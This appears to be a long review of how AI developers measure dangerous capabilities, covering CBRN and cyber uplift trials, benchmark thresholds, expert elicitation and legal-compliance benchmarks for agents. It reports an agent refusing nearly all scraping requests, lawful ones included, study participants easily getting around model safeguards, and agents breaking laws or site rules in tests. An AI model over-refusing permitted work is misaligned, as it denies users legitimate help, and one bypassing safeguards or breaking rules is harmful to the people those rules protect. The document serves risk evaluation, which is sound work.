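Only ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each. Asking many questions can help researchers estimate how models affect those ten people despite the small number, but it can't show that they are typical of novices. Some participants also had experience testing language models.

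Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices, both without models. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the result does not show that novices with models would beat experts given the same time.

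The models alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices beat every model alone. That result is less convincing because a few participants found exam questions online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for the exam early to limit the effect.

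Models showed no benefit on one set of tasks, a long virology problem on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without them. Everyone received a key scientific paper for the problem, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to search the literature, where models might have helped most. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, so the result is hard to interpret.

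The paper's abstract reports that 89.6% of participants with access to models had little difficulty getting around safeguards. This claim is stronger than the evidence, which is only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. People who never encountered a refusal would also have had nothing to report.

### Trials from 2026

Later trials have mostly tested planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports the study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights in which 527 simulated attackers planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Ackerman and Behlendorf, who developed the framework for biological questions, co-wrote the paper. The published version doesn't name the model.

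Some participants wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on the next. Others planned only with the model or only without it. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. In at least one type of attack, these effects went in opposite directions, so a study that measured only one of them would have been misleading.

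The graders did not know which plans had been written with the model's help. They included 46 technical specialists and 32 experts on how terrorists and criminals operate. Four to six graders rated each plan, and another expert joined when their scores differed too much. Graders found expert-level instruction in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, but only the radiological plans met the study's standard for material uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

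The standard for material uplift was strict, requiring an effect to remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, reach at least 10% of the rating scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks. A model's failure to improve existing plans also matters little to an attacker who starts from nothing. The lack of material uplift in biology is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the radiological result is of danger.

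Nobody carried out the plans, so experts estimated their chances of success. Active Site's trial suggests that such estimates may be too high when novices have to do the work. If graders overrated all the plans equally, the comparison between groups could still be sound, but the estimated probabilities of a successful attack would be too high.

Anthropic included two uplift trials in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one on writing virology protocols and one on planning a biological catastrophe. According to *RSP Evaluations*, protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Claude Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol. In the planning trial, graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

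The drop from 6.6 failures to 4.3 suggests progress, but the figures may be noisy. People using Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, averaged only 5.6 failures. It is also unclear how much closer an attacker gets to success by making fewer failures. One critical failure is enough to ruin an experiment, so the improvement matters most to someone who can find and fix the failures that remain.

### Why tests and trials disagree

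Tacit knowledge is the usual explanation for the gap between written tests and laboratory trials. Active Site's participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Benchmarks also tend to use expert-written technical questions that a novice would not know how to ask.

But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. The models' clearest benefit was on the cell task, which requires careful handling and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Participants had more trouble getting useful help with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is in choosing the right sequences and materials. The models often gave them the wrong ones. Participants with models requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

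The way people used the models probably mattered too. In ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 got almost full marks for designing DNA fragments when it worked as an agent. Active Site's participants had access to models from the same series. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that the models had some of the ability novices needed and the novices did not manage to use it. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often beat assisted novices also suggests this.

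Active Site gave every participant four hours of training in using language models, yet 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them diagnose problems. Heavier use did not predict success on the cell task, but people who were struggling may have asked more questions, so this doesn't show that using the models more wouldn't have helped.

The models' age limits what the trial can show about current models, but it can't explain why the 2025 results disagreed. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Newer models may be easier for novices to use, or may do more of the planning. In ABC-Bench's laboratory runs, for example, a model wrote the program that directed a robot to assemble DNA.

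Low statistical power explains part of the disagreement. Active Site's results are compatible with a moderate benefit, but its main outcome required success at three difficult tasks. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers to individual questions, so their participants had many more chances to show an improvement. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. They conclude that AI currently helps people mainly with digital tasks, while physical work remains a substantial barrier.

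### What a benchmark score can predict

After about 15 years in and around biodefence, Turner wrote a review of hundreds of papers, which he introduces in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The review mainly covers what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The trials suggest that this distance depends on the user, the task and the quality of the questions. Experts can make a benchmark more accurate by correcting its answer key, but this won't show whether a beginner can use the answers.

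Expert-written benchmarks used to be more informative about risk because models did badly on them. If a model scored lower than specialists on questions about a necessary step, a developer had some reason to think it could not replace a specialist. METR (2026), in an essay by one of the laboratory trial's authors, argues that benchmarks alone are insufficient for assessing risk now that models outscore experts on most of these tests. A high score does not show whether the model would help an attacker a great deal or hardly at all.

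Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the results of past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores. Analysts would fit a regression of the form

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where *U* is the uplift, each *B* is a model's score on a benchmark, and each *β* is the weight that best fits the trials so far. Developers could then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift was worrying. The idea is sensible, but there are far too few comparable trials to estimate the weights reliably. Several of the existing trials also gave participants a choice of models, so it is unclear whose benchmark scores the analysts should use.

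METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. Cost may be less of an obstacle than SecureBio suggests. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Most of a trial's cost is also fixed, so adding another model is relatively cheap. METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money, since Active Site's trial took four people more than a year.

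Timing is a more serious problem, because developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. METR's proposal therefore relies on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards after release if a later trial finds a danger. They can't do this once they have published a model's weights, so for those models they need the evidence before release.

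## Deciding what level of ability is dangerous

Even after evaluators have measured a model's ability accurately, someone has to decide how much ability would justify holding the model back. Gekker and colleagues describe two common starting points for this decision. A developer can work backwards from a risk it considers unacceptable, or ask whether the model exceeds what attackers can already do.

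Gekker and colleagues want the threshold to meet three requirements. Evaluators must be able to measure it fairly easily. If the threshold is "high-school level", for example, experts, at least, should know what that looks like. The threshold must also match the threat model, so that there is reason to think the feared attack becomes more likely once a model reaches it. Finally, experts who examine the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it.

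In the example of the insider at a water company, "can write malicious code" would be an easy threshold to test but a poor measure of the threat, because basic security products might stop the code before it did any harm. Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at damaging code that spreads through the network in 10% of attempts, which is closer to what a security practitioner would worry about. But they don't explain why the danger should begin at 10% rather than 2% or 30%.

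They consider agreement crucial because any ambiguity in a threshold's wording gives the developer room to argue once the scores are in and a release date is near. So they prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds, since experts can usually agree more easily on whether a model did something than on how much harm would follow.

### Hours of work or resemblance to earlier models

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how differently a developer can write thresholds for two dangers. METR wrote it for a hypothetical company to adapt, and it may not represent METR's ideal.

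A model reaches the cyber threshold if it could carry out damaging attacks by itself, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. METR's test for this is whether the model can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to check the identity of anyone using the model's advanced cyber abilities and monitor for misuse.

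A threshold as definite as METR's leaves less room for dispute, but it leaves some. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview took over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network in six of ten attempts, a task estimated to require 20 hours of human work. Taken at face value, that is well past METR's threshold. But this was a single exercise without active defenders, so a developer who wanted to dispute the result could still ask practitioners whether it was hard enough to count as an attack.

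METR's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a model whose expert-level guidance significantly raises non-experts' chances of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Nobody can measure that directly, so METR's hypothetical company compares a model's scores on biological benchmarks with those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of these three models had decided, as a precaution, that their models might have reached a similar threshold. If the scores are similar, the company presumes that the new model has reached the threshold unless later evidence, such as a laboratory uplift study, indicates otherwise.

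This comparison takes little effort to apply and is easy to agree on, but it is somewhat circular. The three developers acted because they were uncertain, and the comparison turns their uncertainty, along with any faults in the tests they used, into a standard for everyone else. Its main merit is that the developer has to produce the evidence for relaxing. METR doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be, so a developer could try to rely on the inconclusive laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, though a careful one probably wouldn't consider that trial enough.

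Another option is to use human experts' scores as the threshold, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) does for biology. On BioLP-Bench, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% and experts 38.4%. On ProtocolQA, which also tests troubleshooting, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% and experts 79.0%. A model could therefore exceed the threshold on one test and fall just below it on the other, even though the two tests measure similar skills. The result also depends on which experts took the test.

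### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8 and was still listed as current on December 2, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording on cyberattacks that the three leading developers had in force in July.

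| Developer and danger | The model crosses the threshold if it can... | What experts have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such a weapon and use it | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Whether any test resembles those specialists' work |
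| OpenAI, cyber ("High") | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Which targets are reasonably hardened |
| OpenAI, cyber ("Critical") | Find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | What counts as novel, and how many systems are "many" |
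| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help enough with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm would have happened without generative AI |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the consequences. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Even wording about ability, such as "reasonably hardened", needs interpreting. GPT-6 Astra defeated the AI Security Institute's hardened network but not the targets that Irregular called fully hardened, and security practitioners would have to decide which of these is closer to "reasonably hardened".

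Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy postponed the decision, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. The company still restricts what its models do in this area. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. Developers deciding how to handle a dangerous model therefore have options besides releasing or withholding it.

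Such safeguards also hinder legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests. The company still blocked work such as virology and toxicology, which has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

Few of these policies define their thresholds with numbers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for stating thresholds quantitatively, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". The review covers an older version of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI was a partial exception, as one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

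No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what chance of this it would accept. Without that figure, experts have nothing to compare their estimates of a model's risk with. The companies also scored almost nothing for seeking outside views on how much risk to accept. That decision depends on values as much as facts, and a virologist has no special authority to make it.

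Companies have some reason to avoid numerical thresholds. xAI's draft policy contained specific thresholds, but its final version, from August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, which xAI released the month before, had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. The timing doesn't prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but the draft had let outsiders notice that Grok 4 exceeded some of them.

### When the developer's judgement decides

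Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It would instead have developers make a strong written argument for safety. This avoids tying a decision to a benchmark that models might saturate within months, but it also postpones the debate to the stage at which Gekker and colleagues least want it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge these arguments.

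In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The relevant domain experts are AI researchers, and those on a developer's own staff have an interest in the answer. Anthropic made the verdict matter less by promising beforehand to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

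Judgement was also decisive in biology. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documents, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, since it gave specific information that saved even experts a lot of time. Yet nobody in Anthropic's virology trial had produced a complete protocol with the model. No score determined which finding mattered more, so someone had to decide that the time saved outweighed the unfinished protocols. That seems right to me as a precaution.

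The threshold for new weapons is harder still. In May 2026, Anthropic revised it to fit the threat model better. A model now meets the threshold if it would let a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. This makes the threat much clearer, but the threshold is nearly impossible to test directly because evaluators could hardly recruit enough of those specialists for a human baseline. When Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 fell short of replacing such people, it had to infer this from easier comparisons.

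### How expert elicitation works

When no test can measure a risk, analysts can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts to estimate it. Many versions descend from the Delphi method. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the method's principles are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants, where serious accidents are too rare to provide enough data.

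SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, uses a version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. An expert might guess that an attack has a 40% chance of success, with a range of 25% to 60%, and be 80% confident in the range.
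2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss them with a moderator.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate alone.
4. The analysts combine the second estimates mathematically.

The range and the confidence figure are meant to reduce overconfidence. The discussion is meant to help the experts find ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to reach agreement.

The procedure doesn't remove every bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists three that affect expert surveys: the framing of the question, the selection of respondents, and anchoring, which is the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen.

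### From a benchmark score to the chance of an attack

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the method on one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large American company and now needs working malware. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The SaferAI team showed security experts five puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

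The team invited 20 people, and seven stayed to the end. They worked in two groups, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. The team discarded answers from two people who misunderstood the question, so only five people's estimates remain for the harder puzzles.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve (fastest human team's time) | Final estimates, group A | Final estimates, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
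| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The groups started with similar views but ended up disagreeing widely. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model able to solve hard technical problems would help them greatly. Group B thought that the puzzles were isolated exercises, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. It also thought that few criminals would know how to use a model well.

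Suppose a developer had promised to add safeguards once a model doubled the criminals' chance of success, to 50%. Group A's estimates would have required the developer to act on a model that solved the four-hour puzzle, while Group B's would not have required action for any of the five puzzles. The average estimate for the hardest puzzle is about 58%, but nobody in either group gave a figure close to that.

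The team had split up colleagues from the same organisation, so the gap probably doesn't reflect two employers' opinions. The discussions may have widened the gap. One member of group B wrote that the conversation had persuaded them to think less about a puzzle's difficulty and more about whether it resembled a real network. Some participants also felt tempted to raise their estimate with each new puzzle simply because the puzzles kept getting harder. With two or three people on each side, these effects can't be separated from real differences of opinion.

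Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't resolve the question, because the experts disagreed about what solving them means. Tests closer to real attacks would help more. Models have since completed long attacks on simulated networks, which answers part of group B's objection, but not the doubt about whether ordinary criminals can use the models well.

SaferAI's larger study covers whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios and estimated the damage in each as

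expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker each year × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If an attack has three such steps, with chances of 80%, 50% and 50%, it succeeds 20% of the time.

Nine of the 43 security experts the team approached agreed to take part. They estimated the factors for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, making up to 50 estimates each in two rounds. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. But an error in a quantity changes the result by the same proportion, and if two experts differ by a factor of two on each of the four terms, their final answers can differ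 by a factor of 16.

The experts also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the group's might be expected to give a wider range. For each expert, the team measured the correlation between this distance and the width of the range, and found values from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8. One expert's estimate of a factor with AI was a third of the figure the team had supplied for the same factor without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Closeness to the average doesn't prove that an estimate is accurate, because the whole group could be wrong.

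To get estimates on a larger scale, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. They also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, but I would put little weight on that, since one model played all five and its mistakes are likely to appear in each.

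AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They think publishing the numbers is useful mainly because it lets experts pinpoint their disagreements. Anterola and colleagues used a similar calculation to look for thresholds that all developers could share. They had to supply many of the cyber figures themselves, as illustrations, and they found the evidence for biology too limited to propose a number.

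### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, nevertheless put numbers on biological risk. Its panel consisted of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. About three-fifths of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The panel estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

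| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA customers and orders | 0.4% |

Most developers' thresholds lack estimates like these. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% implies at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, which a company could compare with a stated tolerance if it had one. The last row also suggests that the danger of a given ability depends heavily on the protections in place.

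The panel was much worse at predicting when AI would reach these abilities. Most members did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached another listed ability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. The superforecasters also expected these abilities too late, so the error wasn't limited to biologists.

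The estimates of risk also seem unreliable. By the panel's own estimates, the risk should have risen to about 1.5% once o3 reached the virologists' level. But in Parry and colleagues' later survey, the median estimate for 2028 was again about 0.3%, even before the respondents learned the laboratory trial's results. The two panels had different members, and some of the later respondents may have been counting on safeguards. People may also exaggerate when asked how a single dramatic event would change their minds. Parry and colleagues also found that forecasts converged after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's answers, which is more encouraging if the evidence persuaded them than if they were only following the group.

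### How far to rely on the experts

The case for having experts set thresholds is that a score doesn't show how dangerous a model is until someone connects it to an attack. A machine-learning researcher can report that a model solved a puzzle that took the fastest people four hours, but only someone who has broken into networks would know whether criminals get stuck on problems like that one. Group B's objection was useful, even if its numbers were too low, because it identified what the next test should measure.

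Misjudging the speed of AI progress matters less when a threshold is tied to ability, because the threshold doesn't depend on when a model will reach it and the developer can test each new model. The error does harm when a company uses forecasts to decide how soon to prepare. A developer that believed the 2025 panel might have postponed its biological safeguards for five years. Domain experts have no particular advantage in predicting AI progress, so developers should get their timelines elsewhere and test early whatever the forecast.

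Disagreement and misjudged consequences are harder to avoid. People who worry about a danger are more likely to study it and to accept an invitation to estimate it, and the Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of its panel from workshops on AI and biosecurity. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the evidence then available did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. Still, the superforecasters in the 2025 study, who had no biosecurity careers to defend, gave similar estimates of the risk to the experts. This is some evidence that the experts weren't simply inflating the importance of their own field, although both groups could have made the same mistake.

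A developer can act without waiting for the experts to agree. Before testing, it can ask them what each possible score would imply, as SaferAI did, and publish the range of answers along with the threshold. It can then take precautions at the level that worries the more cautious experts, and fund the study most likely to show whether they are right. In SaferAI's pilot, that would have meant adding safeguards to a model that could solve the four-hour puzzle, then measuring whether people with limited skills could build more with it than without it.

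## What lawyers contribute and what the law asks of evaluators

Virologists and penetration testers judge how much a model's help would matter to an attacker. Lawyers help decide which actions are unlawful when an evaluation tests whether an AI agent breaks the law. They also advise evaluators on whether they may run a test and who may see its questions.

Lawyers play a substantial part in few published evaluations. In tests for weapons or cyberattacks, they usually check other people's work, as when outside lawyers helped Li and colleagues compare the WMDP questions with US export controls. The tests that lawyers have helped design mostly concern website rules, copyright and data protection rather than mass-casualty weapons. Unlike dangerous-capability evaluations, these tests measure what an agent does rather than what it is able to do.

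Regulators still care about such behaviour. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its list of possible sources of large-scale risk includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the model's position would have. An AI agent is not a legal person, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that it can still do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did them.

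### Deciding what counts as breaking the law

Lawyers can make an answer key more reliable by choosing cases in which the law is clear. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave agents commercial tasks such as choosing the main picture for a company's web page. Bloomfield and Kolt both work in law faculties. Half of the 200 available images came from the US National Park Service and were free to use, and the other half came from a commercial picture library. The two halves looked alike, but each file's metadata showed its copyright status. Every task could be completed lawfully without using a copyrighted picture.

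Hui and colleagues considered only US law and avoided situations where a fair use defence would be plausible. This makes the answers easy to justify but leaves out the disputes where a lawyer's judgement matters most. Even in clear cases, a company might already hold a licence for the picture, so the team defines a violation as a use that would infringe copyright without a licence or a defence. Under neutral instructions, agents and people without legal training had similar violation rates. When told to respect intellectual property, agents chose copyrighted images substantially more often than people did.

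A good legal test also includes conduct that the law allows. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six agents by telling them to scrape, or automatically copy, the landing pages of popular websites. Of the 1,895 sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated visitors should avoid. The other 269 did not. Two legal professionals on the team helped develop the method for labelling the sites. GPT-5.2 applied the labels. The team checked 15% of the sites by hand and agreed with about 98% of the model's labels for terms of service and 99% of those for robots.txt.

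When told simply to scrape, five of the six agents almost always scraped the prohibited sites. Claude Opus 4.6's results under other instructions show why the permitted sites were important.

| Instruction to Claude Opus 4.6 | Prohibited sites it did not scrape | Permitted sites it did not scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with the site's rules | 40.1% | 16.4% |
| No instruction to comply, but the prompt contains the rules | 83.6% | 8.2% |
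| Ignore the site's rules | 99.7% | 98.5% |

When a user told Claude to ignore the rules, it refused nearly every request, lawful or not. An evaluator who tested only prohibited sites would have wrongly concluded that it obeyed the rules almost perfectly.

ScrapeBench is better evidence of whether agents respect website owners' wishes than of whether they break the law, because its labels record what owners wrote, which a court might not enforce. US courts often decline to enforce terms that a visitor never clearly accepted, and 101 of the prohibited sites relied on robots.txt alone. Imperial and colleagues also note that when a site says nothing about scraping, the risk of breaching a contract is lower, but scraping may still be unlawful.

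Leaving out legal justifications can distort a score more seriously. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in six areas of EU law, comparing each action with a fixed list of unlawful choices. The models acted legally between 38.1% and 55.3% of the time. In one example, an insurer's agent has to check whether a claimant was in a car that another driver filmed. The list allows the agent to analyse the claimant's face because she has consented, but counts reading number plates as unlawful.

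A data-protection lawyer would first ask whether the insurer had another lawful basis for reading the plate, such as a legitimate interest in investigating the claim. Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge that EU data-protection law allows such justifications and describe their test as a preliminary assessment. The models may therefore have broken the law less often than the scores imply.

### When the lawyers' answer is in doubt

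A team that includes lawyers can still produce a doubtful answer key. *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance with...* (Aithos Foundation, 2026) describes LARA, a tool that puts agents in simulated jobs where they can reach their goal only by breaking a particular provision of EU law. Three AI judges compare each transcript with the text of the provision. In the first results, covering ten scenarios and more than 3,000 runs, the 12 models' compliance rates ranged from 7% to 54%.

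Human experts, including lawyers, reviewed the AI judges' verdicts and agreed with 96.7% of them. The figure is encouraging, but the reviewers seem to have started from the judges' verdicts and may have accepted some that they would not have reached alone. The review also can't show that each scenario violates the provision it is meant to.

One scenario is open to question on that point. A team leader asks for an overview of employees' engagement based on their workplace communications, and every model complied. Aithos treats this as inferring emotions at work, which the AI Act bans. But EU guidelines from February 2025 interpret the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and give analysis of written text as an example outside it. If the agents had only emails and similar records, the request may not have broken that provision, though it could still have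 breached data-protection law. When every model fails a question, evaluators have reason to recheck the answer key, in law as much as in virology.

The scenarios were also deliberately hard. An AI auditor playing the user pressured the agent and could read its private reasoning, so the rates do not predict how often agents break the law in ordinary use. A follow-up, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), argues that companies deploying agents cannot ensure they comply by instructing them to, but are still liable.

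How strictly an agent should follow the law is a legal question. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which summarises discussions among more than 40 scholars, notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that automatic enforcement could give rarely used rules an effect that legislators never intended. A benchmark that penalises every technical breach would reward agents for that kind of strictness.

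Many legal duties also depend on what is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which language models judged negligence much as human jurors do, giving more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost. This suggests that evaluators could use people's judgements as a baseline for some legal questions. Other scholars think this baseline is too low for systems that may be able to take more care than people. The right answer can also differ between countries, so a score for "legal compliance" means little unless the evaluator names the country and explains how they interpreted its law when designing the test.

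### Tests that the law restricts

Testing for some dangers could itself be a crime. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can produce child sexual abuse imagery can't lawfully try it in the UK, where making or possessing such an image is an offence even if AI generated it. The evaluator can check whether a filter rejects a request before the model produces anything, but this tests only the filter, not what the model can produce.

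In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this ability. The government also planned to bring together experts in AI and child safety to advise on how to test securely and protect testers' wellbeing. Developers would need this advice as well as legal permission, since a developer with no experience of such material could harm its own staff. UK authorisation would not protect a tester from prosecution in another country.

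Nuclear weapons present a different obstacle because the people who know the right answers are not allowed to reveal them. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is generally secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never saw a government document. A weapons scientist could disclose a secret just by marking a model's answer as correct, so a private company can't build a nuclear benchmark the way SecureBio builds biological ones. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that outsiders may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data and expertise.

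So far, governments have dealt with this problem by running the tests themselves. Specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration have tested Anthropic's models since 2024. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that staff without security clearance could use, and together they built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. That figure does not show how many false alarms it would raise in real use, where almost all questions about nuclear technology are harmless. Outsiders also can't inspect the government's questions, so they have to trust that its specialists asked the right ones.

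Export controls restrict who may take part in an evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that wants a human baseline for questions containing controlled technical information. The company could recruit only "US persons", a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents. It would also have to pay for extra security and get approval for each technical area, which would take 6 to 12 months. After consulting lawyers, the company abandons the baseline. Had it gone ahead, the restriction could still have affected the measurement, because the company would have compared the model with a smaller and possibly weaker group of experts.

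### The EU Code's rules on expertise

The law has also begun to influence who conducts evaluations. Under Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's Code, evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the field of harm. The Code gives three indicative qualifications:

- A PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk.
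- Having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used.
- Three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

The requirement to combine technical expertise with domain knowledge is more demanding than the list of three qualifications. Any of the three can count as evidence of one or both, so someone who designed a popular biology benchmark could qualify without ever having worked in a laboratory. A doctorate is not much of a guarantee either, judging by the low scores of the ABC-Bench experts.

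Industry objected to such lists while the Code was in draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks the drafters to remove the qualifications required of developers' internal teams. It argues that no evidence links credentials such as a PhD to better evaluations, and that prescribing them would favour one type of assessor over a more diverse group. In a large company, for example, researchers may devise a test that security engineers run.

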